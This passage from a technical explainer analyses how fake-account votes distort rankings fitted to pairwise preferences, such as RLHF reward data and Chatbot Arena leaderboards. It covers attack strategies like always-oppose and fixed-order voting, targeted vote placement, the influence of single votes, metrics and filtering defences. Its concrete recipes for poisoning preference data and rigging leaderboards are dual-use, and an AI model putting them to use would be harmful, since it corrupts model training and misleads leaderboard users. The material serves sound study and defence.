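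The unchanged order also hides most of the harm. A's lead over D falls from 1.5 to 0.48 at a 20% share and to 0.04 at 30%, where A's win rate against D is 51%. Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share that they order oppositely, is still 1, its maximum, at 30% because it ignores the size of the gaps. With 1,000 votes per pair, the random error in the difference between two scores would be about 0.045, larger than the gap between A and D. In a real dataset of that size, the four items would appear in close to random order. If the accounts flipped honest answers instead, a 30% share would leave A 0.55 ahead of D.

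The results for individual pairs differ from those in the table. Neighbours' scores are 0.5 apart, and taken alone, each neighbouring pair reverses at a Sybil share of only 19.7%. At 30%, most votes favour B over A, C over B and D over C. But A still beats C with 51% of the votes, so the majorities form a circle: A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss such circles in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. No set of scores can agree with every majority in a circle. The fit instead ranks by total wins, and A's remaining advantage over C and D keeps it in first place.

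At 35%, the totals and the majorities disagree in the other direction. A still beats D directly, with 53% of the votes, yet A is last in the table and D is first, because A now loses to B and C by enough to outweigh its win over D. A developer who checked only the votes between A and D, the honest voters' first and last choices, would see nothing wrong.

Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing all the votes on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. If every pair has such a label, the fitted order depends on how many rivals each item beats, as in Copeland's voting rule. With honest votes, this has the advantage that an item which beats every other by a majority always comes first. Fake votes have no effect on a pair's label until they overturn the majority. In the four-item example, this makes the ranking more fragile at first and less fragile later. When the neighbouring pairs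 reverse at 19.7%, A and B tie with two victories each, and C and D tie with one. The ranking doesn't fully reverse until 38.8%, when D beats A.

With the ordinary fit, an operator who wants only to put B above A needs far fewer votes than always-oppose voting takes. The accounts vote for B in every comparison that includes B and against A in every comparison that includes A. B then leads A by 100 points among Sybil votes instead of 33.3, and the necessary Sybil share falls from 30.6% to 12.8%. The whole gain comes from B's comparisons with C and D, where always-oppose accounts would have voted against B. If the operator can also choose which pairs to judge, voting only on A against B takes even fewer votes, since each vote is a win for B and a loss for A. About 35% of that pair's votes, or 6% of all votes, would then be enough.

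A real annotator who prefers B to A has a similar reason to vote falsely for C and D over A. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

### The effect of a single vote

The fitted scores must make each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and this also determines how far one vote moves each score. If an attacker reverses a recorded vote between i and j so that i now wins it, i gains one win and j loses one, while the number of votes on each pair stays the same. The scores must then shift until i's predicted wins rise by one and j's fall by one.

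If the gap between i and j widens by a small amount, i's predicted wins against j rise by that amount times

cᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

This number is large if the pair has many votes and the two items are evenly matched. Statisticians collect these numbers in a table called the information matrix, H. Its diagonal entry for item i is the sum of cᵢⱼ over all of i's opponents, and its entry for a pair i and j is −cᵢⱼ. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) identifies this matrix as a weighted graph Laplacian, a standard description of a network, in which the items are points and the votes form the links between them. The shift in the scores is roughly

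Δs ≈ H⁻¹(uᵢ − uⱼ)

where uᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in item i's place, so that uᵢ − uⱼ has +1 at i and −1 at j. Only differences between scores matter, so H has no inverse until somebody fixes one item's score and deletes that item's row and column.

The formula is easy to check with two items. If i has won 73 of 100 votes, changing one loss to a win should widen the score gap by about 1/(100 × 0.73 × 0.27), or 0.051. The exact change, from ln(73/27) to ln(74/26), is also 0.051.

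A larger table can be pictured as an electrical circuit in which each pair is a wire that conducts in proportion to cᵢⱼ. If one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, the voltage at each item is the shift in its score. The change in the gap between i and j is the effective resistance between them, which is low when many good conductors connect them, directly or through other items. Statisticians use the same quantity to measure sampling error in honest votes, so a false vote moves a ranking most where the ranking is least certain. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) explains that most earlier analyses of sampling error relied on a single number for the whole network and so got the error rates wrong.

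A false vote shifts an item's score most when the item has few comparisons. If an item has 10 votes against evenly matched, well-established opponents, reversing one vote shifts its score by about 1/(10 × 0.25) = 0.4, enough to raise its predicted win rate against an equal from 50% to 60%. With 1,000 such votes, the shift is 0.004. Scores are also easier to shift when the comparisons are lopsided. Reversing one of 100 votes moves the score by about 0.2 if the item won 95% of them, compared with 0.04 if it won half. New items, and items compared only with much weaker rivals, are therefore easy to manipulate.

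A Sybil account can normally add votes but not reverse existing ones. An added win for item i raises its actual wins by 1, but the extra comparison also raises its predicted wins by p, the model's probability that i wins. The net push on the scores is therefore 1 − p times that of a reversal. If an item has a 5% chance of winning, a false win for it pushes the scores 19 times as hard as a false win for its opponent, so an attacker gains much more by voting for the underdog than for the favorite.

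When the changes are small, the effects of many votes on the scores approximately add up. If 100 annotators each make an error on an evenly matched pair, and the errors are equally likely to favour either item, one item typically ends up with a surplus of about 10 votes. If 100 Sybil votes all favour the same item, the surplus is 100. The approximation gets worse as the scores move, because the win rates in H change with them, so for large attacks the developer has to refit the scores.

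Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this kind of calculation in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They estimated the influence of every vote in a dataset, dropped the most influential ones and refitted the scores to confirm the result. Dropping two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. It had lost those two votes to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th, which fits the rule that surprising results shift scores the most.

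GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other chatbot in the set, but the top two were so close that a tiny change in its score was enough to change the leader. Votes that change the leader would seldom be picked by chance. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. In MT-bench, a smaller set in which experts judged six chatbots on carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. These experiments removed votes instead of adding false ones, but adding a few votes would presumably also have reversed the top two in Chatbot Arena.

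### Why a vote between B and C can change A's rank

If annotators judge all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank items by total wins, as the Borda count does. Suppose A is one win behind B, and an attacker reverses two votes that B had won against C. A's total stays the same, but B's falls by two, so A moves ahead of B. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses the link to the Borda count to explain why an attacker can promote one chatbot by voting on others.

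With unequal comparisons, A's own score usually changes too. The reversal leaves A's actual wins unchanged, but B's lower score raises A's predicted wins over B, and C's higher score lowers A's predicted wins over C. A's score must adjust to keep its total predicted wins the same. In the formula for a single vote, this adjustment is the average of the shifts in A's opponents' scores, weighted by cᵢⱼ. A's score falls if most of its evenly matched comparisons were with B and rises if most were with C.

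Suppose three items have almost equal scores, and annotators have compared A with B 100 times but A with C and B with C only 20 times each. If the average of the three scores stays fixed, changing one vote between B and C from B to C raises C's score by 0.067, lowers B's by 0.042 and lowers A's by 0.024. A therefore gains 0.018 on B and loses 0.091 to C. If A was behind B by less than 0.018, it now ranks above B, even though its own score has fallen. An attacker who wants A to overtake B can therefore vote against B in any comparison, as long as the vote doesn't go to an item that might overtake A.

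Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that once enough votes connect all the items, any new vote can influence any item's rank. But some votes leave the gap between two items unchanged. If annotators have compared A only with D, a vote between B and C moves the scores of A and D by the same amount, so both may move past other items but their order relative to each other can't change.

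## Measuring the damage with Kendall's tau and other yardsticks

An attack can reverse a ranking, promote a single item, or compress the scores without changing their order, and no single metric measures all three effects. A common metric for comparing rankings is Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938.

### How to calculate tau

Take two rankings of the same n items, such as the true ranking and one fitted to votes that include false ones. The items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Then

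τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the fitted order is B, A, D, C. The two rankings differ on the pairs A, B and C, D and match on the other four, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here.

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At 0, they agree on half the pairs. Unrelated rankings have an average tau of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 for ten items and 0.07 for 100. A tau of 0.3 could therefore easily arise by chance in a ranking of ten chatbots, but not in a ranking of 100.

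Tied pairs are neither concordant nor discordant, but Kendall's original formula, now called tau-a, still counts them in the denominator. A later version, tau-b, multiplies the number of untied pairs in one ranking by the number in the other and uses the square root of the product as the denominator. Suppose the true order is A, then B and C tied, then D, and the fit orders the items A, B, C, D. Five pairs are concordant and none are discordant, so tau-a is 5/6, or 0.83, and tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91. Neither reaches 1, although the fit contains no errors. Fitted scores rarely tie exactly, but true values such as ages in whole years often do.

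Some papers use Kendall's name for a distance, the number or share of discordant pairs, so a larger value means more damage. If d is the share of discordant pairs and there are no ties, then τ = 1 − 2d. The rankings therefore agree on 80% of pairs when d = 0.2, but on only 60% when τ = 0.2.

*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the symbol d_τ, which looks like a distance, but the formula gives the ordinary Kendall's tau. The paper compares the ranking after the attack with the one the attacker wanted, so a high value in its results means the attack succeeded.

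### What tau misses

Moving the last item to first place reverses its order with each of the other n − 1 items and leaves every other pair alone. Each reversal turns a concordant pair into a discordant one, so

τ = 1 − 2(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 1 − 4/n

When one item climbs k places in a ranking of n items and the others keep their order, Kendall's tau falls by 4k/(n(n − 1)). A targeted attacker who moves the last item to first place therefore leaves tau at 0.96 among 100 items, but at 0 among four. The largest rise that Fleisig and colleagues produced with false votes alone was 20 places in a ranking of 55 chatbots, which would have left tau at 0.97 if the other chatbots had kept their order.

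Tau also gives every reversed pair the same weight. If four items have true scores of 5, 1.02, 1.01 and 1, reversing either the top two or the bottom two lowers tau to 0.67. Yet honest voters would prefer the top item to the second in 98% of comparisons, while they would split almost evenly between the bottom two.

Datar and colleagues met this problem in a dataset of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Five kinds were so close that the most popular of them would beat the least popular only about 60% of the time. These five make up 10 of the 45 pairs, so reversing their order would lower tau from 1 to 0.56 but make little difference to people choosing sushi. Datar and colleagues say their defence improved tau only slightly on this dataset because the scores were so close.

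Squeezing the scores closer together does not change tau, as the four-item example in the previous section showed. The true scores in that example were 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the Sybil accounts always voted for the worse item. The table also lists the relative score error, which is the size of the errors in the scores divided by the size of the true scores.

| Sybil share | Kendall's tau | Relative score error |
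|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.97 |
| 35% | −1 | 1.12 |

The relative error rises steadily, so it gives warning long before the ranking reverses.

Smaller score gaps matter most when the scores are used for training. If β is the strength of RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.5, a lead of 1.5 points multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 20. At a 30% Sybil share, the lead is only 0.04 points, and training raises those odds by just 8%. Some training methods divide rewards by their spread, which restores the gaps but also magnifies the errors in them.

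### Matching the measure to the attack

| Measure | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | Untargeted attacks that reorder many items | One promoted item in a long list; squeezed scores |
| Relative score error | Untargeted attacks that squeeze or reverse the scores | Which items gained or lost |
| Weighted accuracy | Untargeted attacks that reverse items far apart in quality | Swaps of near-equals; squeezed scores |
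| Top-k overlap | Targeted attacks that move items into or out of the top k | Changes within the top k or below it |
| Places gained by a target | Targeted attacks on a ranking | Damage to other items |
| Attack success rate | Targeted attacks on a reward model or policy | Damage outside the attacker's chosen cases |
| Held-out accuracy | Heavy untargeted attacks, if the held-out votes are honest | Targeted attacks; moderate random flipping |
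| Behaviour of the policy | Attacks that change its answers to the test prompts | Changes on prompts that nobody tests |

The relative score error is calculated after shifting both sets of scores so that each averages zero. It is the square root of the summed squared errors divided by the square root of the summed squared true scores. A fit that gives every item the same score has an error of 1, and so does a fit that orders the items correctly but doubles every gap. Datar and colleagues calculate the error on the exponentials of the scores, scaled to add up to 1, which makes errors in the top items count most.

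*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses tau together with accuracy and weighted accuracy. Accuracy is the share of pairs with unequal true values that the fit orders correctly. Weighted accuracy weights each pair by the gap between its true values. In the four-item example, swapping A and B gives 83% accuracy and 90% weighted accuracy. Moving D from last to first gives 50% and 40%.

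An outlier can dominate the weighted accuracy. If A's true score were 100 instead of 1.5, a fit could reverse the order of B, C and D and still have a weighted accuracy of 99%.

For targeted attacks, the obvious measure is how far the target moved. For the developer, top-k overlap, the share of the true top k items that stay in the top k, measures the damage to the part of the list that people read. If the last of 100 items jumps to first place, the top-10 overlap falls to 90%, which shows the damage more clearly than a tau of 0.96.

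Which attack looks worse can depend on how a target's rise is measured. Fleisig and colleagues compared a simple rule for choosing false votes with a slower method that recalculated the scores to find the best vote each time. The slower method moved 23 chatbots up by more than ten places, compared with 21 for the rule, but it put only eight into the top five, compared with 15 for the rule.

Ma and colleagues measure the target's position by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. In one test, their simulated attacker edited votes on the ages of people in 30 photographs, and a least-squares method then turned the votes into scores. With full access to the data, the attacker put each of five chosen photographs first, a reciprocal rank of 1. But Kendall's tau between the result and the attacker's desired ranking was only 0.16 to 0.34.

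The desired ranking differed from the original only in the target's position, so the attack must have scrambled much of the rest. In data from an Irish election with 14 candidates, the same attack produced exactly the desired ranking. Reciprocal rank alone can't distinguish these two outcomes, although a developer would notice the scrambled ranking much more easily.

A reward model's attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen cases in which the model prefers what the attacker wanted. This rate needs to be compared with the clean model's rate on the same cases. If the clean model preferred the attacker's choice in 40% of cases, a success rate of 60% is a gain of only 20 percentage points.

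### Held-out accuracy and the behaviour of the policy

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it gives the winning answer the higher score, using votes kept out of training. Tau makes sense only among answers to the same prompt, because scores for different prompts have no common zero. With two answers per prompt and no ties, tau is either 1 or −1, and its average over many prompts is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 67% corresponds to an average tau of 0.34.

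Wu tested how well this measure detects random errors. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a randomly chosen fraction of the 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs, then trained reward models on the altered data. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. For the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points to chance.

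These drops look small partly because the clean model was only about 17 points better than chance, so the 4.5-point fall erased about a quarter of that lead. The average score margin between winning and losing answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% wrong labels for this model and 33% for one with two billion parameters. At 10% wrong labels, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from its clean counterpart. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because newly correct rankings offset new errors. Retraining on the same votes would probably have changed some rankings too.

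Wu's test labels were free of the added errors. In a real attack, a developer who sets aside a random sample of votes for testing will set aside Sybil votes too. Suppose honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and 40% of the votes come from accounts that always choose B. A then gets only 44% of all votes, so the reward model learns to prefer B. On the held-out votes, this model would be right 56% of the time and a model that preferred A only 44% of the time, so the developer would choose the wrong model. On honest votes, the figures would be 27% and 73%.

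A targeted attack can raise held-out accuracy. If honest annotators are evenly split on a pair, no model can predict more than half of their votes. When 30% of the votes come from accounts that always choose the same answer, that answer gets 65% of the total, so the corrupted model predicts 65% of the votes correctly instead of 50%. Splitting the data by account doesn't solve this, because an operator with many accounts will have some on both sides. The test votes have to come from people the developer has recruited and checked separately.

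Testing the policy directly avoids some of these problems, but it requires an independent judge. Wu used a less demanding substitute, best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the answer it scores highest from several candidates. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model chose among them, and the clean reward model scored the choices. Selecting with the clean model improved this score by 0.335, while selecting with a model trained on 50% wrong labels did not improve it.

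Yet the corrupted model's scores for its own choices kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who tracked only the training reward would have seen apparent progress. Best-of-N is milder than full RLHF because it doesn't change the policy. Wu's judge was a model fitted to HH-RLHF votes, so its verdicts measure how far selection departed from the clean model's preferences, which may differ from what people would have liked.

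### What to treat as the true ranking

All these measures except the direct study of behaviour need a ground truth, meaning a ranking or a set of labels that the attack hasn't affected. Researchers get it in three ways.

In simulations, researchers set the true scores and generate honest votes from them. This makes every error measurable, but the honest voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, with no shared biases or circular preferences. The choice of scores also affects how fragile the ranking looks. Datar and colleagues drew the exponentials of their scores uniformly between 1 and 100. About half of their 200 items are therefore within 0.7 points of the best one, so small errors can reorder them.

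The choice of voters matters as much. In one of their simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew each annotator's reliability evenly from −1, for someone who votes against the true scores, to 1, for someone who follows them. The average reliability is zero, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can learn almost nothing, however many votes it gets. Its poor results in this simulation are weak evidence of how it would perform on data in which most people are honest.

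Researchers can use real annotators when outside facts give the correct ranking. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, tested rankings of texts by difficulty and of countries by population. But honest people can be wrong in the same direction. About 20% of the 8,017 votes on Ma and colleagues' photographs contradicted the people's real ages. Annotators can judge only how old someone looks, so more honest votes won't correct the ranking of a person who looks young for their age. False votes could even raise tau if they happened to push against such an error. Developers also collect preferences mainly for questions that have no right answer, so there is no outside fact to compare the ranking with.

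The third option is to fit a ranking to the votes from before the attack, as Fleisig and colleagues did with more than 100,000 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). This works for any dataset, but it treats false votes already in the data as part of the truth. It can also favour one method over another. Datar and colleagues used Rank Centrality to fit their true sushi scores and then compared their own defence with it. They acknowledge that this gave Rank Centrality a big advantage.

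When tau is measured against the pre-attack fit, it starts at exactly 1 because the ranking is compared with itself. When it is measured against outside facts, it can start far lower. Without any false votes, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit reaches only 0.58 on one set of face ages and 0.34 on one set of reading levels. If attacks brought both down to 0.30, the final values would be the same, but the falls would be 0.28 and 0.04. Half of each fall is the net share of pairs that the attack put in the wrong order, which would be 14% for the face ages and 2% for the reading levels.

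The fall from the clean tau includes some chance variation, because any new batch of votes moves the scores a little. Researchers can estimate that variation by adding the same number of honest votes to the clean data, refitting the model, and repeating this several times. If honest votes often lower tau by 0.02, a drop of that size after an attack is weak evidence that the fake votes did damage.

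## How many fake votes it takes to overturn a ranking

In published experiments, attackers with 30% of the votes sometimes barely changed a ranking, while attackers with 0.1% sometimes moved an item 15 places. These results don't conflict, because the attackers had different aims, knowledge and data. Datar and colleagues provide the most detailed figures for untargeted attacks on score tables. They simulated hostile voters using four strategies and tested a filter against them.

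### Scores from a random walk

Datar and colleagues attacked Rank Centrality, which estimates Bradley-Terry scores from a random walk between items. At each step, the walker picks a random rival of the current item and moves there with a probability equal to the rival's share of the votes between the two. Otherwise it stays put. The walker spends more time on items that win often, especially against other strong items. The long-run fraction of time spent on each item estimates exp(sᵢ), scaled so that the estimates sum to 1. If an item has fewer rivals than the most widely compared one, the walker sometimes picks no rival and stays put, so having many rivals doesn't by itself raise an item's score.

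If one of two items won 73 of 100 votes, the walker leaves the weaker item with a probability of 73% and the stronger one with a probability of 27%, so it spends 73% of its time on the stronger item. The estimated score gap is ln(73/27), or about 0.99, the same as in the usual fit. With more than two items, the two methods still approach the same scores as votes accumulate, if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. False votes can make the scores differ, because the walk balances moves into and out of each item, while the usual fit matches each item's predicted wins to its actual wins.

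### Four hostile strategies

The simulation had 200 items. Voters compared about half of the possible pairs and cast 100 votes on each, or roughly a million votes in total. Datar and colleagues drew the voters for each pair at random, so the Sybil share of the votes equaled, on average, the hostile share of the voters. They tested four strategies for the hostile voters. Two were the always-oppose and flipped voting described earlier. In the fixed-order strategy, the hostile voters agree on a random ranking and always vote by it. In the mixed strategy, they choose either honest or always-oppose voting for each pair, with equal probability.

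The table gives Kendall's tau between the true ranking and the Rank Centrality ranking, averaged over ten runs. Without hostile voters, tau was 0.97. The last column shows the effect of the filter, which a later part of this section explains.

| Strategy | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 30% with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Always-oppose | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
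| Flipped | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Mixed | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

At a 30% share, always-oppose voting left tau at 0.15, so about 57% of pairs were in the right order. Datar and colleagues call this ranking essentially random. The ranking collapsed suddenly, although the relative score error rose steadily, from 0.17 at a 10% share to 0.31 at 20% and 0.46 at 30%.

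A Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by total wins when they are compared equally often, which explains most of the collapse. The exponentials of the true scores were evenly spaced from 1 to 100, so items near the top were almost equal. An item at 100 beats one at 90 in only 53% of honest comparisons. Under the total-wins rule with unlimited votes, always-oppose accounts reverse neighbours at the very top once their share passes 16%, and neighbours in the middle of the list at about 30%. At that point, the better half of the items is in reverse order, while the worse half is still in the correct order. Tau would then be about 0.13 under this rule, close to the 0.15 in the simulation.

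The fixed-order attackers knew nothing about the items, but up to a 20% share they damaged the ranking slightly more than the always-oppose attackers did. Among always-oppose votes, the win rates of neighbouring items differ by only about half a percentage point. A random order puts two items of nearly equal quality a third of the list apart on average, so their win rates among the hostile votes differ by about 33 points. At a 10% share, this separates their overall win rates by about 3 points. Many items change places because the honest gap between the first item and the twentieth is only about 2 points.

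The attack works only if all the fake accounts vote according to the same ranking. If each account made up its own, their votes would largely cancel out, and the effect would resemble that of random clicking.

Flipped votes hardly changed the ranking, as the math predicts when they make up less than half of the total. They still compressed the scores, with a relative error of 0.29 at a 30% share. A developer who tested a ranking only against flipped votes would greatly underestimate how much the same number of fake accounts could distort it with a different strategy.

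The theorem that always-oppose voting defeats Rank Centrality guarantees much less damage than the simulation found, so only the experiments show that the error can be large. If the exponential of the best item's score is twice that of the worst item's, the theorem guarantees only that the relative error is at least about 0.1% at a 30% share, even with very many items.

### Ten kinds of sushi

Datar and colleagues also tested hostile voters on the 5,000 sushi rankings. Tau starts at 1 in this test because they treat the ranking before the attack as the true one.

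Always-oppose voters reversed no pairs at a 5% share, one at 10%, four at 15% and 14 at 20%. At 20%, tau was 0.38, far below the 0.72 in the simulation. It was lower even though each pair had many more votes, because several kinds of sushi were almost equally popular. Hostile voters who all followed the same fixed order did less harm at 20%, leaving tau at 0.69. Their effect varied from run to run because, with only ten items, a random order can happen to resemble the true one.

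Attackers did the least damage (tau of 0.85) when they started from the reverse ranking and randomly swapped some items. The swaps would make the accounts look less alike, but they also turned some hostile votes into honest ones.

### Removing voters who are far from the median

Datar and colleagues propose a filter called Byzantine Spectral Ranking. For each item, the developer has a group of voters compare it with the same set of rivals. Suppose there are eight rivals, and honest voters prefer the item to each of them 80% of the time. A typical honest voter gives the item six or seven wins, but a voter who always votes against it gives it none. As long as most voters are honest, the median number of wins is close to what an honest voter would give, so hostile voters can be spotted by how far they are from the median.

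Counting an item's wins doesn't expose hostile voters if the item is average. Suppose four rivals are better than the item and four are worse. An always-oppose voter gives the item four wins over the better rivals and none over the worse ones, and many honest voters also give it four wins in total. The developer can usually tell the two kinds of voter apart by subtracting the item's wins over better rivals from its wins over worse ones. The result is usually positive for an honest voter and is −4 for the always-oppose voter.

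The developer doesn't know which rivals are better, so the filter tries every way of assigning plus and minus signs to them. For each assignment, it calculates every voter's total and how far that total is from the median. It removes voters whose totals are far from the median only if there are enough of them to matter, which was at least five out of 100 in the simulation. Hostile voters can remain if their totals stay close to the median under every assignment, but this limits how far they can push the item's score. The developer then runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

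Eight rivals give 256 possible assignments of signs, but 105 give about 4 × 10³¹. A faster version splits the rivals into small groups and checks each group separately. Datar and colleagues used this version in the simulation, where it raised tau from 0.15 to 0.96 against always-oppose voting at a 30% share. Votes that followed a fixed order were harder to filter out because about half of them agreed with the truth, and tau rose only from 0.55 to 0.80.

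On the sushi data, with always-oppose voting at a 20% share, the full filter reduced the number of reversed pairs from 14 to 11. Against a fixed order, tau was slightly lower with the filter than without it at shares of 10%, 15% and 20%. These differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence that the filter does harm, but they show no sign that it helped.

The filter also has a mathematical guarantee that holds against any hostile strategy, as long as most voters are honest. But the guarantee does not apply to these experiments. With the thresholds from the proof, the fast filter can't remove anyone until there are more than about 10²¹ items, so Datar and colleagues set stricter thresholds by hand for the simulation. The proof also requires more votes as the hostile share approaches one half. For 200 items, the formula requires at least 1,300 votes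 per pair at a 30% share and 20,000 at 45%, while the simulation used 100.

A developer has to plan for the filter before collecting votes, because each voter must compare one item with a whole set of other items. Datar and colleagues used complete rankings of sushi because, they note, most existing datasets lack voter labels and such batches of questions. The filter cannot be applied to the usual data for a neural reward model, in which each answer appears in one comparison.

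### Why no method works against a hostile half

A better filter might tolerate more hostile voters than this one does in practice, but Datar and colleagues prove that no filter can work reliably once half of all voters are hostile. Their proof describes two situations that produce the same data, so a filter cannot tell them apart.

Suppose there are 100 voters. Voters 1 to 50 vote as honest people would if the first half of the items were much better than the second half. Voters 51 to 100 vote as honest people would if the second half were much better. These votes could arise because the first half is better and voters 51 to 100 are hostile, or because the second half is better and voters 1 to 50 are hostile.

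Every possible set of votes is equally likely in the two worlds, so a method that uses only the votes has the same chance of producing any given set of scores in both. Suppose the method has more than a 50% chance of getting close to the true scores in each world. The two probabilities add up to more than 1, so the method must sometimes produce scores that are close to both sets of true scores. This is impossible if the two sets are far enough apart, so in at least one world the method has at most a 50% chance of getting close.

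If hostile voters outnumber honest ones, the surplus hostile voters can give the same answer to every question. Even a method that recognises and ignores them is left with two groups of equal size. Collecting more votes from each person doesn't help, because the data would look the same whichever group was honest.

The developer can avoid this result by using information from outside the votes. If some annotators are known to be honest, for example, swapping the two groups no longer produces the same data. If the votes aren't labeled by voter, the same argument applies to votes instead of voters, so even a small group of very active accounts can reach the limit by casting half of the votes.

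Without outside information, no method could tolerate more than half of the votes being hostile. An ordinary fit can fail with fewer, since always-oppose voters scrambled the simulated ranking with 30% of the votes.

### Corrupted pairs instead of corrupted voters

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) assume instead that the attacker controls all the votes on some pairs and that the votes on every other pair are honest. They study when the honest votes are enough to determine the true scores, and provide algorithms for recovering those scores.

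The developer can recover the true scores because scores have to be consistent across pairs. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1, then A should beat C about as often as a 2-point lead implies. A corrupted result between A and C will conflict with the comparisons that link them through other items. But if the attacker controls half of an item's pairs and makes them all fit one false score, the corrupted half is as consistent as the uncorrupted half, and the developer can't tell which is right.

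Datar and colleagues compare the two models by counting a pair as corrupted if it contains even one hostile vote, so a few hostile voters can corrupt most of the data. If 1% of voters are hostile and each pair has 100 votes, about 63% of pairs are corrupted. The hostile share that Agarwal and colleagues' main algorithm can tolerate therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. A slower algorithm for densely compared items tolerates a corruption rate of one quarter.

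The comparison is somewhat unfair to Agarwal and colleagues, because one hostile vote among 100 has little effect on a pair's result, and their algorithms can handle pairs on which every vote is false. Datar and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice that some pairs are completely corrupted and the rest clean. That is reasonable if the platform assigns pairs at random, but less convincing if Sybil accounts can concentrate on a few pairs of their choice, or if each pair gets only one vote, so that a single false vote corrupts it completely.

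### Attackers who calculate their votes

The four simulated strategies follow simple rules. An attacker who can see the data may do better by working out which votes would produce the desired ranking.

In 2022, Ma and colleagues described how an attacker can construct votes to manipulate rankings from Rank Centrality and a least-squares method. The best-fitting least-squares scores satisfy an equation that links them to the votes, so the attacker can choose the scores it wants and solve the equation for the votes. For Rank Centrality, the attacker designs a random walk that spends the most time on the chosen item, then converts the walk's probabilities back into votes.

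In one simulation with ten items, the attacker wanted to move the second item to first place in the least-squares ranking. Among other changes, the calculated attack removed 40 of the leader's wins over the target. Random changes and simpler rules with the same number of edits did not succeed consistently across 50 trials per target. The vote counts before and after the calculated attack had a correlation of 0.999, which suggests that a developer who looked only at the overall pattern of votes would notice little. The correlation doesn't measure the share of votes the attacker changed, so it can't serve as a threshold for overturning a ranking.

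In tests on votes about people's ages, knowing the exact scores helped attackers more than seeing every vote. Against Rank Centrality, attackers who knew the exact scores but saw only some of the votes put all five chosen photographs first. Attackers who saw all the votes but only the order of the ranking put three of them first, one second and one third. A public leaderboard that displays scores therefore gives attackers the more useful information. Success also depends on how the attack builds the walk, since a second version that built it differently failed for every photograph when either kind of information was incomplete.

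These attackers could delete and reverse votes that other people had already cast. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, criticise this assumption, which also underlies the group's earlier work on untargeted attacks, because nobody can change the result of a finished match or a ballot already cast. Their newer attacker can only add votes while collection is under way, as a Sybil account can. It sees the votes so far but not future ones, and repeatedly adds the vote that looks most damaging. Because each false vote has a cost, it stops when the outcome it wants is sufficiently certain.

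A developer who tries to weaken such an attack by keeping only a random sample of the incoming votes reduces the number of false votes but not their share, because the sample represents the mixture of honest and false votes that arrived. This applies to both sampling methods that Ma and colleagues analysed, one that keeps each vote with a fixed probability and one that maintains a random sample of fixed size.

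The smallest attacks are in *Perturbation Sensitivity of Maximum-Likelihood Pairwise Ranking in Computational Decision Systems* (Yao, Zheng and Long, 2026). The researchers reversed recorded votes and refitted a Bradley-Terry model to see how far an attacker who knew the data could move a target item. They chose the votes at random, with a greedy method that repeatedly picks the vote that helps the attacker most, or with a more elaborate search through groups of votes. The table shows how many places the target moved, averaged over five runs.

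| Data and method | 0.01% of votes reversed | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, random | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| 100 candidates, greedy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| 100 candidates, elaborate search | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| 30 simulated candidates, greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
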